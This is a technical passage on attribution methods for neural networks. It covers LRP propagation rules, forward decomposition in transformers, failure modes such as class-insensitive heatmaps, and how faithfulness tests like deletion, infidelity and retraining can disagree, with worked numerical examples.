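Forward decomposition also works on transformers. Contextual decomposition needs a new pass for each group of features, whereas DecompX (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) and DePass (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) carry one part for every input token in a single decomposed pass.

At the input, the vector at each position comes entirely from the token there. As attention mixes the tokens, each vector becomes a sum of parts from different tokens. Both methods run the network normally, record the attention weights and normalization denominators, and then apply these fixed numbers to each part separately. In the attention example, the output of 5 splits into 3 from token 1 and 2 from token 2, as in CP-LRP.

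The parts still add up to the whole because every step that uses fixed numbers is linear. If a vector x is the sum of parts p₁ + p₂ and the layer multiplies it by a fixed matrix M, then Mx = Mp₁ + Mp₂. Adding a layer's result to its input also preserves the sum. The network computes a token's logit by multiplying the last vector by that token's weights. Multiplying each part by the same weights gives contributions that sum to the logit, provided the final normalization also uses its recorded denominator. Any biases must be added to one of the parts or form a part of their own.

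The activation functions in the feed-forward layers are not linear, and here the two methods differ. DecompX multiplies each part by the ratio of the neuron's output to its input, as the identity rule does in LRP. DePass fixes the neuron's output and divides it among the parts with a softmax. If part m contributes a_m to the neuron's input, its share of the output is

exp(a_m) / Σ exp(a)

In the earlier example network, neuron h₁ has contributions of 2 and −1 and an output of 1. The ratio rule assigns the two parts 2 and −1, while DePass assigns them 0.95 and 0.05. Under DePass, the part that lowered the neuron's activation therefore appears to have raised it slightly.

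The softmax also gives a share of the neuron's output to parts that contribute nothing. If one token contributes 2 and another contributes 0, the second still receives 12%. If one token contributes 2 and 99 others contribute 0, the first receives only 7% and the other 99 share the remaining 93%. In long texts, this could spread relevance widely over irrelevant tokens.

Hong and colleagues call DePass faithful and complete because its parts reconstruct the original hidden states exactly. But, as with REAT, any shares that sum to 1 would do the same.

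DecompX should give the same token scores as a version of LRP that uses fixed attention weights and denominators, the identity rule for activations and the 0-rule for all linear layers, apart from differences in how the two treat biases. Once those numbers are fixed, the whole network is linear, so multiplying its matrices from the input or from the output gives the same result. A backward pass starts from one output and also gives the relevance of every internal neuron for it. A forward pass gives the contribution of every token to every hidden state, so one pass can explain many outputs. However, a forward pass must store many more vectors, up to a million in each layer for a text of 1,000 tokens.

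Hong and colleagues also start DePass from hidden states split by attention head or by neuron, and they trace how much each input token contributes to a chosen direction in a hidden state.

### The rules by component

| Component | Obstacle | Available rule | What the rule holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm and LayerNorm | Gradient times input sums to almost zero | CP-LRP and AttnLRP: linear layer with a constant denominator | Root mean square or standard deviation |
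| SiLU and GELU | Slope times input differs from the output | Identity rule | Ratio of output to input |
| Gated unit | Gradient times input counts the product twice | Half-rule | Nothing, but the split is always equal |
| | | Constant gate | The gate |
| Weighted average in attention | The weights depend on the input | CP-LRP: all relevance to the values | Attention weights |
| | | AttnLRP: half to the weights, half to the values | Nothing, but the split is always equal |
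| Softmax in attention | Equal scores of zero still produce positive weights | AttnLRP: Taylor expansion with a bias | Slopes at the actual scores |
| Added position vectors | Token and position share one vector | Epsilon rule for a sum | Nothing |
| Rotary encodings | Position acts only through the attention weights | Half of the relevance of each rotated query and key | Nothing, but the split is always equal |
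| Mamba state update | The coefficients depend on the input | MambaLRP: linear update | The coefficients |
| Feed-forward neuron, forward pass | The activation function is not additive | DecompX: ratio of output to input | The ratio |
| | | DePass: softmax over the parts | The neuron's output |

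## What goes wrong when a rule does not fit its layer?

A badly chosen propagation rule still produces a heatmap, which may look reasonable, so the user has to look for problems. Attributions can change when a programmer rewrites the network without changing its function, or stay the same regardless of which class they are supposed to explain. The theory behind a rule may support many other rules equally well. Part of the score may also never reach the input.

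### Equivalent networks with different attributions

Suppose a network computes y = abc at a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, so y is 24. You et al. use this product to examine the half-rule, which gives each of two factors half of the relevance. If the network computes ab first and then multiplies by c, c receives 12 and ab receives 12, which is split into 6 for a and 6 for b. If the network computes bc first, a receives 12 and c receives only 6.

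| Method | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-rule, (ab)c | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Half-rule, a(bc) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Equal split over all three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The half-rule therefore violates implementation invariance. Leave-one-out doesn't, because setting any factor to zero makes the product zero in both networks. Treating the multiplication as a single step with three factors also removes the discrepancy.

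Someone who wants an explanation of the internal steps could reply that the two networks perform different steps. This is a good reply when two networks have learned different ways to solve a task, but it is weaker here because the order of multiplication is a programmer's choice, and multiplying by c last doesn't make c more important.

Programmers face this choice in linear attention, a variant of attention without the softmax. The layer multiplies queries, keys and values, and can start with either the queries and keys or the keys and values. You et al. built both versions with the same weights and trained them to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The team shrank the images to 14 × 14 pixels and treated each pixel as a token. Both networks computed the same function and reached 85% accuracy, but their AttnLRP attributions correlated at only 0.79.

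The half-rule explains why. If the layer multiplies queries and keys first, the values receive half of the relevance, and the queries and keys receive a quarter each. The tokens being attended to therefore get three quarters, through their keys and values, and the token that attends to them gets one quarter. If the layer multiplies keys and values first, the queries receive half, so the attending token gets as much relevance as the tokens it attends to.

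Neither version agreed with leave-one-out (correlations of 0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical attributions for the two networks, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so an implementation-invariant method can still disagree with leave-one-out. The experiment doesn't show how much the problem affects standard transformers, where the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping.

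An older case involves batch normalization, a common layer in convolutional networks. During training, it rescales each neuron's values using their mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples. After training, it uses stored constants, so it only multiplies and adds. Merging it into the weights and bias of the preceding convolution then leaves the network's outputs unchanged but can change the attributions.

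Suppose a neuron computes z = a − 3b at a = 2 and b = 1, and batch normalization multiplies z by −1, turning −1 into 1. The positive-only rule passes the relevance back through z to its only positive term, so a receives everything. If batch normalization is merged into the neuron, the neuron computes −a + 3b, and the same rule gives everything to b. The merged version makes more sense because b raises the result and a lowers it. The 0-rule gives a −2 and b 3 in both versions. In ReLU networks, the 0-rule equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function, provided that biases receive their own share of the relevance.

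According to You and colleagues, earlier researchers solved the problem by merging batch normalization layers before running LRP, a step called canonization. This does not work for the layer normalization in transformers, because its mean and standard deviation change with every input. You and colleagues suggest treating larger parts of the attention block as single units but have not developed or tested such a method.

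A practitioner can check for this failure without knowing the correct attributions. They can merge the batch normalization layers, regroup a product or combine two successive linear layers, confirm that the outputs stay the same, and compare the attributions before and after the change.

### Explanations that ignore the class

An explanation of "cat" should usually differ from an explanation of "dog". With the positive-only rule, the two can be almost identical. To see why, suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 75% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 25% to the other. The explanation of one class starts at neuron 1, and that of the other class at neuron 2:

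| Layers passed | Starting at neuron 1 | Starting at neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.516, 0.484 | 0.484, 0.516 |
| 10 | 0.5005, 0.4995 | 0.4995, 0.5005 |

Each layer mixes the relevance further, and after ten layers the starting point hardly matters. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) prove a general version of this result in *When Explanations Lie*. Passing relevance through a layer multiplies it by a matrix, and under the positive-only rule that matrix has no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The class can then change only the heatmap's overall scale, which is lost when software normalizes the heatmap for display.

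Convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where each neuron passes relevance only to a small patch. It can also fail if a rule uses negative shares. Suppose each neuron in the example passes 2 times its relevance to the neuron below and −1 times to the other. Starting at neuron 1, the relevances become (2, −1) after one layer and (5, −4) after two. The explanations of the two classes become more different, but their positive and negative scores grow in magnitude and increasingly cancel. Sixt and colleagues observed a similar trade-off with the alpha-beta rule. It still converged at the usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1. Sufficiently large values prevented convergence but produced noisy heatmaps.

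To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues inserted pairs of random relevance vectors near the output, propagated them back toward the input and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. They tested various LRP rules and related methods on the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Almost all reached a similarity of at least 0.99, with the 0-rule and DeepLIFT as the main exceptions. Even on a six-layer network, the median similarity for the positive-only rule exceeded 0.999999.

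DeepLIFT avoids convergence because negative weights turn positive contributions into negative ones and vice versa, so the two kinds keep influencing each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

They also ran two tests on the heatmaps, comparing them with SSIM, a measure of image similarity that equals 1 for identical images. In the first, they explained a random class instead of the correct one. The converging methods scored close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The second was a parameter-randomization test, proposed by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, which replaces the network's parameters with random numbers, starting from the last layer. The converging methods still produced similar heatmaps after randomization had reached the convolutional layers.

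Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) report the same insensitivity to the class in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. For each of 50 photographs, they explained VGG-16's top two classes and ranked the pixels by the absolute value of their relevance to each class. The correlation between the two rankings rounded to 1.00 for every rule except the 0-rule, for which it was 0.76.

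Some of this similarity may be legitimate, because the two most likely classes often resemble each other and may depend on the same pixels. Taking absolute values also hides changes of sign. But a correlation of 1.00 means these rules are of little use for finding out why the network preferred one class to the other. A rule that is sensitive to the class can still explain the network's output poorly. When Gibaru and Nyiri blurred patches of the image in order of relevance, the 0-rule predicted the effects only slightly better than a random map, while the positive-only rule did much better.

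An explanation can highlight the right object without depending on the answer it is supposed to explain. Arras and colleagues found that the positive-only rule located the relevant objects well in a network that answers questions about images of simple shapes. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trained a similar network and compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer, a wrong answer and a different question. The highlighted regions moved when the question changed, but there was no visible difference between the heatmaps for the correct and wrong answers.

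This is possible because the network combines the question with image features before its final layers, so the question changes the activations that determine how the rule divides relevance. The choice of answer only changes where the relevance starts, and the layers below remove most of that information. If someone altered the final layers so that the network detected spheres instead of cubes, the explanation would not show the change.

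### Attempts to restore class sensitivity

Contrastive explanations subtract the heatmap for the other classes from the heatmap for the target class. In the two-neuron example, this leaves 0.001 and −0.001 after ten layers. If software then scales these values up to fill the colour range, the result looks informative even though the original heatmaps were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues conclude that subtraction doesn't solve the underlying problem. Another contrastive method introduces negative relevance at the final fully connected layer. This makes the heatmaps more class-sensitive, but Sixt and colleagues expect the effect to disappear in networks with more fully connected layers.

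Another solution is a composite rule set, such as the 0-rule for the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule for the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, this makes the heatmaps respond to the class and to randomized parameters. But the relevance still converges within the convolutional layers. If these layers end in a grid of 8 × 8 positions, the layers above can brighten or darken the heatmap at each position but have little influence on which details stand out there. A composite is therefore more reliable for showing which part of an image supported a class than for showing which details did.

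The composite works less well on ResNet-50, where Sixt and colleagues found that it did not prevent global convergence. ResNet-50 averages over all positions before its only fully connected layer, and in their experiments this layer gave every position the same relevance vector in the backward pass. The last convolutional layers also have a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 convolutions are enough to mix relevance across the whole image.

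### What randomization tests can show

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped develop LRP, argue against using parameter randomization to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They point out that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do poorly on randomization tests but outperform the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in tests that blur parts of the image.

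One reason is that the tests reward noise. SSIM includes the factor

(2 cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where A and B are corresponding patches of the two heatmaps and C is a small constant. If both heatmaps are independent noise, their expected covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A random-number generator would therefore appear to respond strongly to the network's parameters. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps gradient methods to pass.

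Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should keep some of its structure when the upper layers change. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no change to the upper layers can make that patch matter. In one experiment, they randomized VGG-16 from layer 12 upwards and left the earlier layers unchanged. Both before and after, LRP gave little relevance to the lake and grass and highlighted facial features and the outline of a fish. Randomizing one layer may also have little effect on the output of a residual network, because skip connections carry activations past that layer. In ResNet-34, the logits before and after such a change were still clearly correlated.

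These arguments show that a randomization score is hard to interpret by itself, because a high similarity may be correct and a low one may be due to noise. But they don't refute the convergence proof, which doesn't use SSIM or random parameters. They also don't explain why explanations of two different classes in the same unchanged network should be nearly identical, unless the classes depend on the same evidence.

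For a practitioner, comparing classes is therefore the more useful check. An image of a cat and a dog works well, because the two explanations should highlight different animals. The comparison should use the signed scores before any normalization. If the two sets of scores are almost proportional, the explanations do not show what distinguishes the classes. Propagating random relevance from different layers, as Sixt and colleagues did, can then show where that information disappears.

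### The freedom in deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition seemed to offer a principled way to choose rules, but Sixt and Landgraf argue that it leaves too much freedom in the choice of root point, the input at which the neuron's output is zero. For the neuron 3a − 2b at a = 2 and b = 1, each of the following root points divides the output of 4 differently:

| Root point (a, b) | Difference from the actual input | Share of a | Share of b |
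|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | a and b are lower | 6 | −2 |
| (2/3, 1) | only a is lower | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 1.5) | a is lower, b is higher | 3 | 1 |
| (2, 3) | only b is higher | 0 | 4 |

All four points contain possible ReLU activations, and all four divisions conserve relevance. The last division assigns all the relevance to b, although b lowers the output. This is a legitimate way to explain why the output is 4 rather than the 0 it would be if b were 3, but the theory gives no basis for ranking this comparison above or below the others. Shapley values follow uniquely from a set of requirements, but Sixt and Landgraf note that deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

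In a network with several layers, the consequences depend on whether the root points change with the input. If they are constant near the input, the method reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root point. With a root point of zero, this is essentially gradient times input. Montavon and colleagues wanted to avoid the instability of gradients, so this result undermines one of the main reasons for the method.

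If the root points change with the input, their rate of change affects the relevance in the layers below. The theory places almost no restriction on this rate, so a user could choose root points that justify practically any explanation. The theory also permits the positive-only rule, even though this rule can make the heatmap independent of the class.

The approximation itself can also fail, because a linear expansion of a ReLU network is exact only while the gradient stays the same, which limits how far the root point can be from the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the region of valid root points. They then tested whether the usual rules stay within it, using 1,000 random inputs to an untrained three-layer network. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input. In the same test, 13.85% of the root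 points produced exactly the same network output as the input, so they could not explain why the output was not zero. The experiment disproves the claim that the root points are always valid, but it doesn't show how often they fail in trained networks.

A rule's derivation from deep Taylor decomposition is therefore weak evidence that its explanations are faithful. The derivation still helps users see what comparison the rule makes, but only experiments can show whether the rule works. Likewise, the lack of a derivation is not a strong objection to the flat rule or to the alpha-beta rule with α = 2.

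Gibaru and Nyiri propose another foundation. They consider all the ways to pass relevance through the network without losing any, and select the one whose proportions match a chosen reference at every neuron. Using the signed terms of each sum as the reference gives the 0-rule, and using only the positive terms gives the positive-only rule. The solution is unique once the user chooses a reference, but they acknowledge that their theorem does not determine which reference to use or guarantee faithfulness.

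A practitioner can calculate the root point that a rule implies and check whether it has the same gradient as the actual input. They can also compare several rules with equally good derivations. If a feature supports the output under one rule and counts against it under another, its sign depends on the choice of rule, and the practitioner needs a separate reason to trust either sign.

### Relevance that does not reach the input

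Biases can absorb a large part of the score, and a heatmap that omits them doesn't show how much. Gibaru and Nyiri measured this share on 200 photographs with VGG-16. On average, biases received 92% of the logit under the 0-rule, 32% under their version of the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, and 16% under the positive-only rule. The pixel and bias scores together matched the logit to within about one part in a million, so the 0-rule had not lost any relevance. But its positive and negative pixel scores largely cancelled, and their sum was only a small part of the logit.

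The stabilizer ε in the epsilon rule removes relevance, and even small losses compound from layer to layer. If every layer keeps 90% of the relevance, only 19% remains after 16 layers.

Relevance can also disappear when a rule allows none of a neuron's inputs to receive it. If a neuron's sum is −2 − 1 = −3, the positive-only rule has no positive term to assign relevance to. This cannot happen to an active ReLU neuron without a bias, but it does happen in networks whose hidden values can be negative. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with GELU activations, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the positive-only rule lost a median of 45% of the output. The losses occurred where a skip connection and the layer it bypassed both contributed negative values. Dividing the relevance among the negative terms in such cases (2/3 and 1/3 in the example above) restored conservation.

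The alpha-beta rule can have the opposite problem. The condition α − β = 1 ensures conservation only if a neuron has both positive and negative terms. Gibaru and Nyiri give the example of a neuron with a relevance of 12 and only positive terms, 2, 1 and 1. With α = 2, a standard implementation distributes 24, because there are no negative terms to receive −12. The input scores of the whole example network then sum to 18 instead of 6. Their correction applies the positive-only rule to such neurons, so the neuron in the example passes on 6, 3 and 3.

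Scores can be very large even when their total is correct. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the corrected rule with α = 2 and β = 1 conserved the output, but the absolute values of the scores added up to 21 times the output in the median case. Small relative errors in such scores could change the total considerably.

To find these problems, a practitioner can record each layer's total relevance, total absolute relevance and relevance assigned to biases. A sudden drop or jump in total relevance shows which layer needs a different rule. A rapid increase in total absolute relevance is a warning that large scores are cancelling. Repeating the calculation with a smaller ε shows how much relevance the stabilizer has removed.

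Relevance sums cannot reveal when a rule leaves out a component and gives its relevance to something else. For example, CP-LRP conserves relevance through an attention layer but assigns none to the queries and keys. One can test for such an omission by changing the component directly, for instance by replacing a query with one from another input. If the output changes, the component has an effect, and its relevance is zero because the rule leaves it out.

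## How is faithfulness tested, and do the tests favour one family?

Relevance sums and comparisons between classes can expose a faulty rule, but they cannot show that an explanation is faithful. To test faithfulness, researchers usually change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Perturbation methods also produce their explanations by changing the input and observing the output, so these tests may favour them.

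### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes features in order of attribution and records the model's score after each removal. If the explanation is faithful, removing the most relevant features first should lower the score quickly, and removing the least relevant first should keep it high for as long as possible. Each order gives a curve, and a large area between the two curves is evidence that the explanation is faithful.

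In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a model with four features that suits a worked example. Its score depends on which features are present:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All but 1; all but 2; all but 3; all but 4 | 8; 17; 18; 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
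| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| One or none | 0 |

This example compares three attributions for the full input. A consists of the leave-one-out scores. B and C are twice the values that Shanklin and colleagues use, so that each sums to 20, as the scores of a decomposition would. The doubling doesn't change the rankings below.

| Attribution | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
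| A | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 20 |

With the most relevant feature first, A removes features 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. The score falls from 20 to 8, then to 6, then to 0. The other curves follow in the same way:

| Attribution | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 8, 6, 0, 0 | 20, 19, 1, 0, 0 | 6 |
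| B | 20, 17, 5, 0, 0 | 20, 19, 7, 0, 0 | 4 |
| C | 20, 18, 1, 0, 0 | 20, 17, 6, 0, 0 | 4 |

A ranks first, C second and B last by the area under the first curve. The second curve gives the reverse order. The area between the curves favours A but does not show that the two rankings conflict.

An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the most relevant features first. If it uses the same replacement values as the deletion test, it produces the same inputs as deleting the least relevant features first, but in reverse order. All these tests use only the ranking of the features, so they cannot show whether 8 is the right share for feature 2 in B.

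### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two related measures for text in 2020. Both take a small set R of features, such as the two with the highest scores:

- Comprehensiveness is f(x) − f(x without R). A high value means that the model depended on R.
- Sufficiency is f(x) − f(R alone). A low value means that R is enough to support the output.

Each corresponds to a single point on one of the deletion curves. In the example, they are the points after two removals:

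| Attribution | Top two features | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 14 | 19 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 15 | 13 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 19 | 14 |

C now has the best comprehensiveness and B the best sufficiency, while A, which had the largest area between the curves, ranks last on both. The ranking also depends on the size of R. With only one feature in R, A would have the best comprehensiveness, because removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average over several sizes, from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens.

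### Infidelity

Infidelity uses the scores themselves instead of their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) define it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* as

E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here, I is a random perturbation that the tester subtracts from the input, and φ contains a score for each feature, expressed per unit of that feature. The product φ·I is the change in output that the explanation predicts. The rest of the formula compares this prediction with the actual change, and lower values are better.

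If the tester removes one of the four features at a time, A has an infidelity of 0, B of 26.5 and C of 31.5. A's infidelity must be 0 because its scores are the changes that this test measures. If the tester instead removes each of the four pairs whose effects we can read from the table, the ranking reverses, and A has an infidelity of 89.25, B of 43.75 and C of 30.75. For example, A predicts that removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score by 2 + 1 = 3, but the score actually falls by 19.

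Yeh and colleagues proved that this dependence on the perturbation is general. Minimizing infidelity is a least-squares regression on the results of the perturbations, so each choice of perturbation has its own optimal explanation. For the neuron max(0, 3a − 2b) at a = 2 and b = 1, and with scores per unit multiplied by the inputs, the optimal explanations are:

| Perturbation | Optimal scores for a and b | Method |
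|---|---|---|
| Set one feature to zero | 4, −2 | Leave-one-out |
| Change one feature very slightly | 6, −2 | Gradient times input |
| Set random groups to zero, with Shapley weights | 5, −1 | Shapley values |
| Set both features to zero together | Any two scores that sum to 4 | Any complete method |

Yeh and colleagues list LRP among the methods that are optimal for the last perturbation. This result requires LRP's scores to sum to the difference between the two outputs, so it would not hold if relevance were lost to biases.

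Low infidelity is therefore evidence of faithfulness only under the perturbation the tester chose. Yeh and colleagues use this to design new explanations by choosing the perturbation. For images, they remove square patches rather than single pixels, because a single missing pixel can mostly be inferred from the pixels around it.

### The circularity problem

Advocates of decomposition distrust perturbation because it can produce inputs unlike any the model has seen. A deletion test also produces such inputs, so these advocates can object to its results for the same reason. A perturbation method may also have already measured exactly what the test measures.

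Huang and Chan (2026) make this second point in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* when they discuss Value Zeroing, a perturbation method that zeroes one token's representation at a time. They say it should in theory be the upper bound in deletion and insertion tests that track the change in probability. The four-feature example shows that this claim is too strong. Attribution A also measures one feature at a time, which does not reveal how features work together, so it is certain to do best only at the first removal. After two removals it has the highest remaining score of the three attributions, and its least-relevant-first curve is the worst.

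Tests can favour decomposition as well. Sarpong and Commey describe using completeness itself as a test of faithfulness, which any complete method passes automatically.

A less obvious case is a version of Huang and Chan's test that freezes the attention weights at their original values. Take the earlier attention layer with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and 8. With frozen weights, zeroing the first token lowers the output by 3 and zeroing the second lowers it by 2, which match the CP-LRP scores. If the weights can change, zeroing the first token's key and value lowers the output by only 1. Whether CP-LRP looks right about this token therefore depends on whether the test freezes the weights.

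### Replacement values and the amount removed

The replacement value used in a deletion test can change how features rank, even in a linear model. Let f = 2a + 3b at a = 3 and b = 1. Replacing a with zero lowers the output by 6, and replacing b with zero lowers it by 3. If a averages 2.5 in the data and b averages 0, replacing each feature with its average lowers the output by 1 for a and 3 for b. An explanation that ranks a first therefore scores better than one that ranks b first when the test uses zeros, but worse when it uses averages.

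Published tests differ widely in what they substitute for missing inputs. According to Shanklin and colleagues, an early image test by Samek and colleagues filled patches of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, while the usual insertion test restores pixels onto a blurred copy. Blurring hardly changes a pixel in the middle of a plain white wall, but setting it to zero turns it black. In text, a mask token is a natural replacement for models that learned to fill in masked words. Ordinary decoder-only models, which predict each token from the preceding ones, are trained without one.

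The amount of information removed can matter just as much. Huang and Chan examine two measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, that avoid a sharp cut-off between important and unimportant words. Soft-NS, a form of sufficiency, keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, scaled to between 0 and 1, and replaces the vectors of the other tokens with zeros. It measures how close the model's output distribution stays to the original. Soft-NC, a form of comprehensiveness, removes tokens with the same probabilities and measures how far the distribution moves.

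The flaw in Soft-NS is that it keeps more words for methods with higher average scores. On film reviews from the IMDb dataset, it kept an average of 80 words for random scores, 20 for DeepLIFT and 8 for Value Zeroing. Random scores ranked second of eight methods on Soft-NS.

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected fraction of words. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 keep 60% of the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.64 and 0.16, which keep 40%. They repeat the test for fractions from 5% to 95% and calculate the area under the curve. After this correction, random scores came last on Soft-NS for the IMDb reviews with two smaller language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. But with the larger Llama-3.1-70B, random scores came fifth of eight methods, ahead of DeepLIFT and two gradient methods.

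The corrected Soft-NC still ranks random scores highly on SST2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews. They came first of nine methods for one of the two smaller models and second for the other. This may be because removing almost any words from a short sentence disrupts it, whether or not the model relied on them. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, has the best average on the corrected Soft-NC, but they used these same measures to help choose how many layers it uses for each dataset and model.

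### Retraining and known ground truth

Retraining tests try to separate a feature's importance from the effect of giving the model unfamiliar inputs. In ROAR (remove and retrain), proposed by Hooker and colleagues, the tester masks the highest-ranked features throughout the dataset and trains a new model on the masked data. The explanation passes if accuracy falls much further than it does after random masking. In KAR (keep and retrain), the tester keeps only the highest-ranked features and checks whether a new model can still learn the task. Sarpong and Commey consider this approach one of the more defensible because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. But it requires training a new model for each fraction of features removed or kept, so researchers have used it only at small scale.

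The retraining test is more neutral because neither family computes the effect of retraining in advance. Its weakness is that it evaluates a different model from the one being explained. Suppose two features always have equal values and the original network uses only the first. A faithful explanation ranks that feature highest, but when it is removed, the new network learns to use the second, and accuracy doesn't fall. The new network may also use information in the mask itself, for example by recognising a digit when the masked pixels follow its outline.

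Tests with known ground truth avoid both problems when the tester knows what the network uses. Yeh and colleagues mention the basic version, which checks whether the highest scores fall on the features known to be relevant. Researchers can plant the relevant features in artificial data, as Shrikumar and colleagues did with DNA patterns, but a network trained on that data may not have learned to use them. If researchers write the network's weights by hand, they know which features it uses.

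Tests on handwritten networks are best at catching clear errors, such as relevance assigned to a feature that the network never uses in its computation. They do not settle every dispute, because knowing the weights does not determine whether b deserves a score in a network that computes 3a + 5b and then subtracts 5b, or how to divide max(a, b) between the inputs when a and b are equal.

Sarpong and Commey describe another approach, which uses explanations during training. Rieger and colleagues penalized a network for relying on unwanted features, as measured by contextual decomposition. If the network then stops relying on them, the explanation must have contained usable information about its behaviour. However, the network might learn to lower the features' scores while still using them, so the tester needs data in which those features are absent or misleading.

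### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues analyse the disagreement by splitting a test into three components. The comparisons are the changed inputs on which the tester runs the model. The assessment rule determines which response counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. They reconstruct eight existing criteria in this form, each of which ranks explanations exactly as the original does:

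| Group | Criteria | What counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation | The scores predict or track changes in the output |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness, deletion, prediction gap on important features | Changing high-ranked features moves the output |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features | High-ranked features are enough, or changing the others has little effect |

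Comprehensiveness and deletion, for example, use the same assessment rule, which is how far the score falls. They differ only in their comparisons, since comprehensiveness removes a single set of features and deletion removes a series of growing sets.

The four-feature model comes from Shanklin and colleagues' proof that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict the other two. Removing a feature never raises the model's score, so the conflict does not depend on erratic behaviour. They conclude that the criteria measure different quantities, rather than measuring the same one with error. "Feature 2 matters" can mean that the output depends on feature 2 or that feature 2 is enough to support it, and each criterion tests a different claim. More precise measurement would not make the criteria agree, so users must choose one that fits their purpose.

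Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the predicted risk by 4 points, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the risk by 4 points, so an applicant who wants to know what to fix needs the leave-one-out scores here. Shanklin and colleagues do not recommend these scores in general, because if either of two factors were enough to cause the full increase in risk, both would score zero.

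This analysis explains the conflicts among perturbation tests better than it explains the dispute between the two families. The framework allows an assessment to use only the model's scores on the original and changed inputs, which excludes claims about the network's internal steps. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness could be defined by the internal computation, which they treat as a rival understanding of the concept. Choosing a criterion by its purpose doesn't decide between that understanding and theirs.

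### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) puts a condition on the changed inputs as well as on the explanation. An attribution is faithful for a given model and a given family of interventions if it meets two requirements:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effects of the interventions to within a chosen tolerance.
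- **Validity:** the model was trained on the changed states that the interventions produce, or explicitly regularized for them.

Madsen and colleagues argue that gradient methods fail the first requirement. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while users usually want to know what would happen without the feature. For max(0, 3a − 2b) at a = 2 and b = 1, the gradient implies that removing a would lower the output by 6, but the output actually falls by 4. Perturbation methods fail the second requirement because common replacements, such as zero vectors and random tokens, lie outside the training data.

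The team works for Guide Labs, and the definition supports its own model, Steerling-8B. This language model is trained to fill in masked tokens, and its developers also mask the whole input during fine-tuning so that the model stays used to missing tokens. For such a model, leave-one-out with the mask token meets both requirements for single tokens, because it measures the effect directly and the model has seen masked tokens throughout training.

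Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline. The path from the baseline to the input runs through blends of the mask vector and each token's own vector, but in training each token is either masked or intact. Only the endpoints of the path therefore clearly meet the validity requirement, although Madsen and colleagues say that the path consists of states the model was trained on. The scores also need not equal the effect of masking a single token, so whether the two agree has to be tested.

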